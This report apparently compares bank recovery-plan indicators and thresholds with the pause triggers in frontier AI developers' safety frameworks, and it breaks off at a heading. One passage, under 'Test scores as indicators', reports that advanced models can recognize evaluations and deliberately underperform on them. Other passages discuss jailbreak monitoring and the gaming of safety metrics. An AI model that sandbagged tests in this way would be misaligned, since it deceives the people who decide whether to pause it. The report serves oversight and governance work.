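# Bank recovery plan indicators as a model for pre-committed AI pause triggers

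## Background on bank recovery plans and AI pause commitments

A recovery plan is a document in which a bank works out, while it is still healthy, how it would restore its finances under severe stress. The plan centers on indicators, which are quantities or events that the bank monitors because they signal rising risk. Each indicator has a threshold, the value at which a set procedure must start, beginning with a report to the managers who must decide on a response. Several developers of advanced AI models have published similarly structured policies, in which they name dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and set out what they will do if one appears, up to halting work on the model. Banks have used recovery plans for longer, and under public supervision, so banking rules are an obvious place to look for ways to make AI companies keep their promises to pause.

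### Recovery and resolution

A recovery plan sets out how a bank's own managers could save it, such as by selling a business, raising capital or cutting costs. A resolution plan guides the public authorities who handle the failure of a bank that cannot save itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners, *Recovery Planning* (2018), distinguishes the two plans by their starting assumptions: a recovery plan assumes severe stress that could bring the bank down, while a resolution plan assumes that the bank has failed.

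The board still runs a bank in recovery, but a resolution authority takes control in resolution. The international standard for resolution is *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries and a few other financial centres. Under this standard, resolution should begin once a firm is no longer viable, or is likely to stop being so, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering, but before losses have wiped out the owners' stake. The authority can then dismiss the directors, override the shareholders, move the sound parts of the business to a temporary "bridge" institution, and make creditors absorb losses by cancelling part of what the bank owes them.

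Under the EU directive that governs failing banks (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024), the bank draws up the recovery plan and a public resolution authority draws up the resolution plan. Large American banks write their own resolution plans, called living wills, and submit them to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Both kinds of plan go back to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, which caught banks and governments unprepared in different ways. Many large institutions had no adequate plan for responding quickly to severe stress, according to a Federal Reserve letter to its supervisors, *Consolidated Recovery Planning for Certain Large Domestic Bank Holding Companies* (2014). They had to improvise large decisions in a hurry, which recovery planning is meant to prevent.

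Governments had no good way to let a very large firm fail. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, markets stopped functioning normally, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion to keep it from failing too. Such rescues can be expensive for taxpayers. They also reinforce the belief that governments will always save an institution that is "too big to fail", as the Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors, notes in *Resolution Implications for Supervisors*. Resolution planning was an attempt to find an option between a chaotic bankruptcy and a bailout.

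### From an international standard to a bank's own plan

The FSB adopted its *Key Attributes* in October 2011, and the G20 leaders endorsed them at Cannes the following month. The eleventh of the twelve attributes covers recovery and resolution planning. It says that every firm whose failure could affect financial stability should have a recovery plan, with credible options for handling both its own problems and market-wide stress. The plan must cover shortages of capital and cash and include processes for carrying out the options in time, and the firm must update it at least once a year. The FSB has since added guidance in annexes, most recently in *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), but the twelve attributes remain the umbrella standard. The standard has no legal force until FSB members write it into their own rules, which the FSB encourages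 through persuasion and peer pressure.

The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 (BRRD) requires each bank to draw up and maintain a recovery plan (Article 5). Under Article 6, the supervisor assesses the plan and can send it back if it is deficient. Articles 7 and 8 extend the duty to banking groups, whose supervisors in different countries get four months to agree on an assessment. Article 9 covers the plan's indicators, which the bank chooses and the supervisor must agree to. The bank must be able to monitor them easily.

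Article 9 also gave the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common standards for bank supervision, until July 2015 to specify a minimum list of indicators. The EBA issued its first guidelines that year. It replaced them with its *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021), in force since 14 February 2022. By then it had spent several years reading banks' plans and had surveyed supervisors on how the indicators performed in the Covid-19 outbreak. EBA guidelines are less binding than the directive. Banks and supervisors must "make every effort to comply", and a national supervisor that does not comply must give the EBA its reasons.

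In April 2026 the EU published a reform of the directive that amends the rules on early intervention (what a supervisor may do to a weakening bank before it fails), the conditions for resolution and how to pay for it. Member states have until 11 May 2028 to put the core of the reform into national law, according to the law firm De Brauw (2026).

American recovery planning rested on guidance from two agencies. The Federal Reserve's September 2014 letter, SR 14-8, applies to eight bank holding companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The Federal Reserve revised the letter on 1 October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk, and had not marked it as withdrawn as of July 2026. The OCC issued its own guidelines for large national banks in September 2016, as Appendix E to its safety and soundness rules, and repealed them effective 1 May 2026 (Federal Register,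 2026). Resolution plans, also called living wills, remain in use, and regulators were still commenting on them in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026).

### Capital, buffers and liquidity

An invented bank can illustrate a few banking terms used throughout this report. It has assets of €100 billion: €20 billion in government bonds, €60 billion in mortgages and €20 billion in loans to companies. It owes €94 billion to depositors and other lenders. The remaining €6 billion is its capital, which is funding that belongs to the owners rather than cash set aside. The bank can lose that amount before it can no longer repay everyone else.

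Some assets are more likely than others to cause losses, so regulators weight them by risk. Suppose that government bonds count at 0%, mortgages at 50% and company loans at 100%. The bank's risk-weighted assets are then 0 + 30 + 20, or €50 billion. The highest-quality capital, mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, is called "common equity tier 1", or CET1. If all €6 billion of the bank's capital is CET1, its CET1 ratio is 6 divided by 50, or 12%.

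The legal minimum for that ratio in the EU is 4.5%, excluding the extra amounts that supervisors set for each bank. Banks must also hold a combined buffer, which varies between banks and is 3.5% in this example. A bank may use its buffer in bad times, but it then faces legal limits on what it can pay out in dividends and bonuses. If the example bank writes off €2.5 billion of company loans, its capital falls to €3.5 billion, its risk-weighted assets to €47.5 billion and its CET1 ratio to about 7.4%. That is well above the 4.5% minimum but below the 8% at which the buffer is full, so the payout limits apply.

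A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) compares the assets a bank can immediately turn into cash with the net cash outflow it would expect over 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100%. With €20 billion in government bonds and an expected outflow of €16 billion, the example bank has an LCR of 125%. If nervous depositors withdraw €5 billion and the bank sells bonds to pay them, the ratio drops to about 94%, assuming the estimate of further outflows doesn't change. The bank would then be below the minimum without having lost money on any loan.

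### Safety frameworks and the meanings of "pause"

AI's closest equivalent to a bank recovery plan is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. These frameworks are written by "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

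Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version that METR examined, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under OpenAI's two levels, a model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

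The analogy to banking is imperfect because a falling CET1 ratio is bad in itself, while a model that crosses a capability threshold may be the product the company set out to build. The usual response to crossing a threshold is to add protections and to halt only if they are not ready.

METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Some of these commitments changed in 2026.

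"Halting development" and "halting deployment" are loose terms, and "pause" is looser. It can refer to four acts. A developer can stop training a model. It can stop its own staff and automated systems from using the model, for instance to write code or do research. It can hold back the model's public release. Or it can withdraw a model that customers already use.

These four acts affect different people and guard against different dangers. Holding back a release does not prevent someone from stealing the model from the company's servers, or prevent harm the model does while the company uses it internally. Stopping the training of the next model does not address risks from the current one. Only withdrawal takes away something the public already has, and customers who have built products on the model will object. It therefore makes sense to use "pause" only for a temporary halt to training,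 internal use or release, to specify which one is meant, and to call the removal of a released model a "withdrawal".

### Six links from a warning to a halt

Six links connect the first sign of danger to a halted model or a rescued bank: signal, threshold, escalation, decision, action and enforcement. In the example bank, the signal is the CET1 ratio. Suppose the threshold is 9%, one point above the level at which the bank's buffer is full, and losses on company loans take the ratio to 8.8%. Escalation means that the risk department reports the breach to senior management and the board. The board then decides whether to respond. If it does, the action is one of the recovery options the bank has prepared, such as selling a subsidiary. Enforcement covers what happens to the bank or its managers if they hide the breach or do nothing while the ratio keeps falling.

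At an AI developer, the signal might be a model's score on a test of whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold would be the score at which the company treats the model as having that ability. This process can fail at any step. The test may miss the ability, or the company may have set the threshold so high that the damage occurs before the model reaches it. A project team with a launch date to meet may not pass the result on. The chief executive may learn of the result and continue anyway. The company may hold back the release but keep running the model on its own systems. There may also be nobody outside the company with the power to object.

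Banking rules are strict about the first four links but surprisingly lenient about the fifth. A breach requires a bank to decide whether to act and to account for its decision, but not to address the problem. Under Article 9 of the BRRD, management may refrain from an action in the recovery plan if it does not consider the action appropriate in the circumstances, but it must notify the supervisor of that decision without delay. The EBA expects a "clear and reasoned explanation" whichever way the bank decides, and leaves it "full discretion" over whether to act.

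A duty to hold a meeting and explain the outcome is a problem for a pause commitment. People fix triggers in advance because they fear that a company with a rival close behind it will find reasons to carry on when the moment arrives, and this duty leaves the company free to do so. Some banking rules do apply whether or not the board agrees, such as the combined buffer's limits on payouts. The Federal Reserve mentions another in SR 14-8, which is that American regulators must take "prompt corrective action" when an insured bank's capital falls below certain minimum levels. But these rules are not part of the recovery plan, and a binding pause trigger would have to borrow from them.

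## The signals a bank monitors and their counterparts at an AI developer

Most of a bank's recovery indicators are figures it already produces for its accounts or its supervisor, or that markets and statistical offices publish. An AI developer has to invent most of its measurements. A board cannot respond to a danger that no indicator picks up, so the choice of signals limits the rest of the plan.

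### The 17 indicators on the EBA's list

The EBA sorts indicators into six categories: capital, liquidity, profitability, asset quality, market-based and macroeconomic. Its minimum list has 17 entries.

Four of the indicators concern capital. One is the CET1 ratio. The total capital ratio also counts weaker kinds of capital, such as long-term debt that absorbs losses if the bank fails. The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets without weighting the assets by risk, in case the weights are wrong. The example bank described earlier has €6 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 6%. The last capital indicator covers MREL and TLAC, two similar requirements that a bank have enough capital and suitable debt to absorb its losses if the authorities put it into resolution.

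Four more indicators concern liquidity. The LCR covers the next 30 days. The net stable funding ratio compares the funding likely to remain in place over the next year with the amount the bank's assets require. The third indicator is the value of the assets the bank could still pledge to the central bank for a loan. The fourth, the "liquidity position", is the bank's own estimate of the cash it could raise, including from sources the official ratios leave out, such as committed credit lines.

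The two profitability indicators are return on assets or equity, and significant operational losses, such as those from fraud or misconduct. For asset quality, the bank monitors how fast its non-performing loans are growing, which are loans that borrowers have stopped repaying or probably won't repay. It also monitors its coverage ratio, the share of those loans' value that it has already written down as expected losses (provisions).

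The market-based indicators are the bank's credit rating, its share price and the cost of insuring its debt against default. The macroeconomic ones are changes in GDP and the cost of insuring government debt.

These indicators react at different speeds. Suppose the example bank has €1 billion of non-performing company loans, with provisions of €0.5 billion against them. A recession begins, and another €1 billion of loans go bad. Non-performing loans have grown by 100% and the coverage ratio has dropped from 50% to 25%, but the CET1 ratio is still 12% because the bank has not recognized any new loss. If the bank then raises its provisions to cover half of the bad loans, it loses €0.5 billion of capital, and its CET1 ratio falls to about 11.1% (ignoring tax and other income). GDP moved first, then asset quality, then profit, and capital last.

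The EBA accepts that capital indicators may leave less time to react than other types, and that capital can take longer to rebuild. It therefore asks banks to add projections that account for when their capital instruments mature. Liquidity, by contrast, can run out within days if depositors panic.

When the EBA consulted on its first list, many respondents wanted only capital and liquidity indicators to be mandatory, arguing that bad loans and poor profits end up in the capital figures anyway. The EBA's *Guidelines on the minimum list of qualitative and quantitative recovery plan indicators* (2015) rejected this on the grounds that profitability and asset quality indicators can reveal a problem earlier and are less prone to distortions in calculation. The recession example supports the EBA, because an indicator that eventually duplicates another is still useful if it moves a year sooner.

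### Opting out, and the changes of 2021

A bank's recovery plan must include indicators of capital, liquidity, profitability and asset quality. It must also include market-based and macroeconomic indicators unless the bank convinces its supervisor that they are irrelevant to its legal structure, risk profile, size or complexity (a "rebuttable presumption").

A similar presumption applies to each of the 17 indicators individually. A savings bank with no listed shares, for example, can argue that it has no share price to monitor. It should then replace that indicator with a more relevant one from the same category where possible, and it must always keep at least one from each mandatory category. The EBA also expects banks to monitor more than the minimum, and suggests optional indicators such as the unemployment rate and the cost-to-income ratio.

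Some banks wanted to limit the list of indicators to things they could control, or at least not to have to report breaches caused by the wider economy. The EBA refused in 2021. It does not rank any type of indicator above another, and a bank that cannot influence GDP still has to consider how a recession would affect it.

The 2021 revision added three entries and removed one. The EBA added MREL and TLAC because authorities had by then set binding targets for them; in 2015 it had considered this step premature. Some respondents objected that these requirements matter only when a bank is close to resolution. The EBA answered that a decline in MREL or TLAC could show the bank was struggling to replace maturing debt. It also added assets eligible for central bank loans, because recent crises had shown their usefulness, and the liquidity position, because banks have sources of cash that the official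 ratios do not capture.

The EBA took the cost of wholesale funding off the list and made it an optional indicator. This is what a bank pays to borrow from large investors rather than depositors. Many banks do not borrow this way, or have so many sources of funding that the figure is not very informative. The EBA can therefore correct the list as it learns from experience, though this correction took six years.

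### What market prices add, and how they mislead

A bank calculates its own capital ratio, and its managers may have reasons to delay recognizing a loss. Outsiders who risk their own money set its share price, which changes every trading day.

A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. At a spread of 2%, protecting €10 million of a bank's debt costs €200,000 a year. If creditors would lose 60% of their money in a default, the spread implies a yearly chance of default of roughly 2% divided by 0.6, or 3.3%. This estimate probably overstates the chance of default, because sellers also want to be paid for bearing the risk, but it doesn't come from the bank itself.

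Credit ratings are opinions rather than prices, and agencies change them in steps. The EBA includes them because a downgrade can quickly change what investors expect, and those expectations can cut a bank off from funding. A market signal can therefore matter even when it is wrong, because lenders who believe a false rumor may refuse to renew their loans and cause a liquidity problem.

Respondents to the first consultation complained that share and CDS prices correlate weakly with a bank's actual condition and often move for reasons unrelated to it. They thought the cost of wholesale funding, an indicator that was later removed, would capture the same stress better. The EBA did not dispute that the signals were noisy, but pointed out that banks could argue for leaving them out. Prices can also understate a bank's trouble, for instance when traders expect the government to rescue its creditors.

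One remedy is to ignore brief movements. In an example from the OCC, the trigger is met when a bank's market capitalization (the total value of its shares) stays below a set limit for a certain period. The drawback is that the warning comes later.

Recovery plans can use noisy signals because a breach does not oblige the bank to act, so a false alarm does little harm. The EBA calls this principle non-automaticity and gives the risk of false alarms as a reason for it. An AI developer that wanted a breach to halt training automatically would need much more reliable signals than banks have.

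### The American list and non-financial triggers

The OCC never set a minimum list. Its handbook suggested possible triggers, many of which match the EBA's: capital and liquidity ratios, returns, asset quality, ratings and share prices. Others are more external, such as the default of an important counterparty, demands for more collateral, or a loss of market share. The handbook also mentioned the loss of critical operations, and allowed qualitative triggers as long as they would have a financial impact on the bank.

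That condition shows how banks compare dangers as different as a cyberattack, a fraud and a recession. Each one costs money, and a bank can measure the loss against its capital. The handbook noted that the recovery options for a cyberattack had to fix only its financial effects, not the attack itself.

The OCC (2024) then revised its guidelines to clarify the role of non-financial risk. According to the *Recovery Planning Final Guidelines Supporting Statement*, a new sentence told banks to consider "both financial risk and non-financial risks (including operational and strategic risk)", and the agency adjusted its definition of a trigger to match. Banks had been less consistent in planning for these risks than for financial ones. Banks already covered by the guidelines had until January 2026 to adapt their plans, and the OCC repealed the guidelines four months later, so they had little time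 to gain experience with the change.

The EBA's nearest equivalent is its indicator for operational losses, which captures an IT failure only after it has caused a loss. The American approach is more useful for an AI developer, because the theft of a model should set off an alarm on the day it is discovered, even if nobody has yet used the model to do harm.

### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of safeguards

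Whether a model is safe to run depends partly on who can access it and what stops them from misusing it, so developers cannot judge its safety from test scores alone. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers use two kinds of measurable proxy together. Key risk indicators (KRIs) track the size of a risk, for example through a model's performance on certain tasks, and key control indicators (KCIs) track how well the safeguards work.

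Both depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally it combines probability and severity, for example by capping the yearly chance of a given amount of damage. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, but found in early 2025 that no developer had explicitly set even its own.

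The controls a model needs depend on its capability and on how much risk the developer will tolerate. Let *R*(*k*, *c*) be the risk from a model with capability *k* and controls of strength *c*. Risk rises with *k* and falls with *c*. If the tolerance is *T*, the developer needs controls strong enough that *R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*. Fixing any two of *k*, *c* and *T* determines the limit on the third. If the developer cannot achieve the controls that the model requires, it must stop development until it can.

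*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security levels come from a scale that rates how well a company protects its models from theft.

The example leaves out the steps in between, which can be illustrated with invented probabilities. Suppose that a criminal group that stole this model would have a 10% chance of causing the damage. If the yearly chance of theft is 30%, the overall risk is 3%, three times the 1% tolerance. If security level 3 cuts the chance of theft to 8%, the risk falls to 0.8%, and the developer may continue. Suppose the next model scores 80%, and thieves would have a 20% chance of causing the damage. With the same security, the risk is 1.6%, so the developer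 must reduce the chance of theft to 5% or less, or stop.

The weak point is the source of these probabilities. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, though they acknowledge that linking test scores to real harm is still difficult. A panel might decide, for example, which hacking task, if a model could complete it, would raise a crime group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Banks estimate loan losses from decades of defaults, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also calls for both kinds of indicator, notes that some AI harms could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little opportunity to learn by trial and error.

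Protection against theft also does nothing about a paying customer who talks the model into helping with an attack. To track this risk, Campos and colleagues propose measuring how often users get past a model's restrictions ("jailbreak" it), for instance by counting such conversations each month. For the most capable models, they want positive evidence of safety, such as the share of a model's components that researchers can reliably explain. As of early 2025, no method could provide strong guarantees of this kind.

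The CET1 ratio combines a risk measure with a control measure. It divides a bank's capital, which represents the protection, by its risk-weighted assets, which represent how much could go wrong. The division works because both are in euros. An AI developer's measures, such as the percentage of hacking exercises an AI system solves and the developer's security level, have no common unit. The developer needs a model of how harm would occur to connect them, and the resulting indicator can be no more reliable than that model.

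### Three metrics modeled on bank capital

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early warning system, MEWRS, for models that developers use internally. The paper tries to build AI equivalents of bank capital measures, borrowing from Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the financial crisis. Mehta applies the system's three metrics to an imaginary research agent, "Model X", using illustrative thresholds.

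Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective amount of computation used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Model X has a *C* of 3 × 10²⁶, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15, and their product is 3.15 × 10²⁵. Its developer has disclosed only part of the information, so *A* could be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, so the incomplete disclosure raises the product to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

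Of these three factors, only computation is close to countable. Autonomy and reach are judgments, and Mehta defines them relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. Mehta considers this an advantage because the scale moves with the technology. The drawback is that a model's score can fall because a competitor's model advances, whereas a bank's capital ratio does not improve because a rival makes riskier loans. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's *A* would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although the model would be exactly as dangerous as before.

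Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. It multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access to the model. Model X's developer spent 1,200 hours, which count as 360 because it had full access (1.0) but low independence (0.3). A hired outside team's 400 hours count as 196, and a government institute's 80 hours count as 32. The 1,680 actual hours come to 588 weighted hours, below the required 1,000.

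This is the easiest of the three to measure, because an auditor could check the hours against contracts and logs. The weights are placeholders, though, and they greatly affect how many hours are required. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the developer would need either 412 hours from a fully independent team with full access or about 1,370 more hours from its own staff. CRTH also measures effort rather than danger. A thousand hours that uncover a serious flaw count the same as a thousand that find nothing, and Mehta says that a well-tested model is not always safer.

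The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model under pressure refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Anyone with a fixed set of tests could produce such a score, but Mehta gives no formula for combining the results. Two laboratories using different tests could therefore correctly report different scores for the same model.

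Developers could manipulate all three metrics, as banks can manipulate their capital ratios. Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk weights, and some have chosen assumptions that make their assets look safer. Basel rules now limit the benefit by requiring a bank to count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of the figure the standard method would give. If the example bank's €50 billion came from the standard method, using its own model could reduce the figure to no less than €36.25 billion, which would raise its CET1 ratio from 12% to at most about 16.6%. Mehta proposes limiting manipulation of ECAR in a similar way, with standard tables for autonomy and reach that do not exist yet. Developers would publish both their own ECAR and the standard one.

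### Test scores as indicators

Most of these proposals rely on a model's performance on tests, which has weaknesses that a capital ratio does not. A test shows what a model did with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it. Someone else may get more out of the model, and better tools can increase its abilities without further training. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to aim for an upper estimate of a model's abilities, to try at least as hard as a real attacker would, and to repeat the tests during training and after release. Also, once models solve nearly all the tasks in a fixed test, the score can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

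Models may also behave differently when tested. Mehta notes that researchers have shown advanced models can recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it. A bank's managers may make the accounts look better before an inspection, but the loans themselves do not change because an auditor is examining them. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks them than a high score is that it has them, since a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. This is a problem for a pause trigger, which depends on the score rising with the danger.

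### Matching the categories

The table pairs each category of bank indicator with the closest candidate signal at an AI developer. Some come from the proposals above, while those for liquidity and profitability are looser analogies.

| Bank category | What it detects | AI candidate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Too little protection for the risks taken | Strength of safeguards compared with dangerous abilities (KCI and KRI) | An agreed unit of risk |
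| Liquidity | Inability to meet sudden demands for cash | Time needed to cut off access to a model or fix a flaw | A standard emergency to measure against |
| Profitability | Losses that will reduce capital | Rate of security incidents and successful jailbreaks | Audited accounts of incidents |
| Asset quality | Hidden deterioration in what the bank owns | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities and of robustness (ARS) | Tests that a model cannot recognize, and auditors to check them |
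| Market-based | Outsiders' loss of confidence | Liability insurance premiums or forecasts | A market price for catastrophe |
| Macroeconomic | Worsening conditions outside the bank | Criminal use of AI, and the speed of progress across the industry | Shared data from competing developers |

Two proposed indicators for the macroeconomic row would require no scientific breakthrough, though both would require companies to share information that they now keep to themselves. Campos and colleagues recommend monitoring external signals such as a rise in AI-assisted cybercrime, which developers could partly observe in their own usage logs. Mehta proposes a "Capability Surge Index" based on how fast ECAR is rising across the leading companies.

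A model's abilities are harder to audit than a bank's balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so someone who hides a loss in one place has to falsify an entry in another. A model's abilities obey no such rule, as Mehta points out, so an auditor has no totals to check. Mehta also anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers built on such uncertain estimates would give false assurance, and answers that the metrics are meant to be tested and corrected in trials. That is a reasonable argument for collecting the numbers, but not yet for using them to halt a company's work.

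The market-based indicators have the weakest counterparts at an AI developer. An AI developer's share price reflects what investors expect to earn, and a model with dangerous abilities may also be very profitable, so the price could rise as the danger grows. Investors can lose no more than their stake, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A CDS-style contract that paid out after an AI catastrophe would also be unreliable, because the sellers might be unable to pay and the buyers might not survive to collect. Insurance premiums could put a price on moderate harms, such as the $500 million cyberattack in the earlier example. For the worst outcomes, which are the main reason for wanting a pause trigger, no market price works the way a bank's share price does when it falls because traders doubt the official figures.

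## Setting thresholds early enough to act

A threshold is useful only if it leaves time to respond. A bank that gets its first warning on the day its capital falls below the legal requirement has little chance of raising more on good terms. Likewise, a developer that first detects a dangerous ability in a finished model can no longer pause before building it. How early a threshold must trigger depends on how fast the situation is worsening, how long the remedy takes and how inaccurate the measurement may be.

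### The five calibration factors

The EBA lets each bank propose its own thresholds, but the bank must be able to show its supervisor that a breach would come early enough for a response to work. The EBA guidelines list five factors for the bank to consider.

The first factor is the bank's overall recovery capacity, or how far its recovery options together could restore its finances. A bank with few options should set its thresholds earlier, because it has little else to try if one fails. The second is how long the options take and how complicated they are. Selling a foreign subsidiary, for example, may require approval from regulators in several countries. The third is how late in a crisis an option still works. Investors may buy new shares from a slightly weakened bank, but they become more reluctant as it gets closer to breaching its capital requirements.

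The fourth factor is the pace of deterioration, which tends to be faster at a less diversified bank. The fifth is consistency with the bank's other risk controls, including its limits on how much risk to take. Otherwise, a recovery indicator might trigger before the bank's everyday warnings do.

Banks should also use a "traffic light approach", in which management receives progressive warnings as an indicator nears its threshold. If the threshold for the CET1 ratio were 10.5%, a bank might report green above 11.5%, amber between 11.5% and 10.5%, and red below 10.5%. An amber reading gives the board notice that a breach may be coming.

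An indicator's level can be misleading on its own. Two banks may both report a CET1 ratio of 11%, even if one has been there for three years and the other was at 12% a quarter ago. If the second bank keeps losing capital at that rate, it will fall below 10.5% in six or seven weeks. The EBA therefore recommends indicators that show deterioration over time, particularly where a bank cannot easily set a single escalation point.

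### A formula for the threshold

The EBA does not give a formula, but most of its advice fits a simple one:

threshold = legal floor + (speed of deterioration × time the remedy needs) + measurement error

A bank's capital threshold generally can't be lower than the top of the combined buffer. A bank that dips into its buffer faces the automatic payout limits and must send its supervisor a plan for restoring its capital. The EBA wants banks to reach the threshold while management can still act freely. It made this explicit in 2021, after finding that banks often set their thresholds too close to the legal requirements. A bank may set a threshold inside the buffer if it can show that its recovery options would work with the buffer partly or wholly used up.

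The example bank from earlier sections has a minimum of 4.5% and a buffer of 3.5%. Suppose its supervisor adds a bank-specific requirement of 1.5%, which raises the floor to 9.5%. In a severe recession the bank would lose 0.4 percentage points of its CET1 ratio each quarter. Its remedy is to sell new shares, which takes two quarters, and its reported ratio may be 0.2 points too high. The threshold is then:

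9.5 + (0.4 × 2) + 0.2 = 10.5%

When the bank reports 10.5%, its true ratio may be only 10.3%. Two quarters later the ratio is down to 9.5%, and the money from the share sale arrives just in time to keep the bank out of its buffer.

If the bank loses capital twice as fast, the threshold must rise to 11.3%. With the old threshold of 10.5%, the true ratio could fall to 8.7% before money from the share sale arrived. The threshold would also need to be 11.3% if losses stayed at 0.4 points a quarter but the bank wanted time to try a second two-quarter option if the share sale failed.

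The formula treats the time a remedy needs as fixed, although a share sale may take longer once investors are nervous. It also requires the speed of a future crisis, which the bank can only estimate from past recessions and stress tests. If the bank adds a large margin for these uncertainties, a moderately bad year could cause a breach. The example bank has a CET1 ratio of 12%, so a threshold of 11.3% leaves it only 0.7 points of room.

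Some banks told the EBA that thresholds above the buffer would discourage them from using the buffer, which exists for bad times. The EBA answered that a breach only requires the bank to consider whether using the buffer is justified and whether to do anything else. That answer would not work for an automatic trigger, because a breach would itself require action.

For liquidity, the floor is the legal minimum LCR of 100%, and the threshold must be above it. The example bank has €20 billion in liquid assets against an expected outflow of €16 billion, so each €1 billion that depositors withdraw lowers its LCR by 6.25 points. If they withdraw €1 billion a day and the bank needs two days to borrow against its mortgages, the threshold should be at least 112.5%. If they withdraw €5 billion a day and the bank needs one day, it should be about 131%, which is higher than the bank's current LCR of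 125%. No usable threshold gives enough warning of a run that fast, so the bank has to find a way to borrow faster, for example by pledging the mortgages to the central bank in advance.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

A developer's capability threshold works in the opposite direction, because the measured quantity rises as the danger approaches. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first company to adopt a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic compared its safety levels to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Unlike those microbes, the systems covered by the higher AI levels did not yet exist, and the company described writing rules for them as "building the airplane while flying it".

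Anthropic's policy used effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. Using three times as much computation, three times as efficiently, increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic was to test its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold. It was also to keep a buffer, so that the tests would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to gain the dangerous ability.

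The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval because an ability can develop between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm should sound at 100 units. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 units and finds nothing alarming. The next test, after a fourfold increase, comes at 396 units and raises the alarm. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model is dangerous. With tests only at every eightfold increase, the second test would have come at 792 units, after the danger point.

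How long this margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the policy's October 2024 version, puts this growth at 35× a year, based partly on an informal estimate. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in under five months and sixfold in about six, so the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about six weeks.

Compute grows by multiples, so the terms of the bank formula have to be multiplied instead of added. There is also an extra term for growth between tests:

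buffer = growth between tests × growth while the remedy takes effect × measurement error

Testing at every fourfold increase used up most of the sixfold buffer. The remaining 1.5 had to cover both the remedy and any error.

Whether that was enough depends on the remedy. A developer can stop a training run within days. If it keeps training while it spends six months building better safeguards, effective compute will grow by another factor of about 6 (the square root of 35), so the buffer must be about 24×, even with perfect measurements. A developer willing to halt can therefore set its threshold much later than one that wants to keep training.

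In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that some former commitments became recommendations for the whole industry.

### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer

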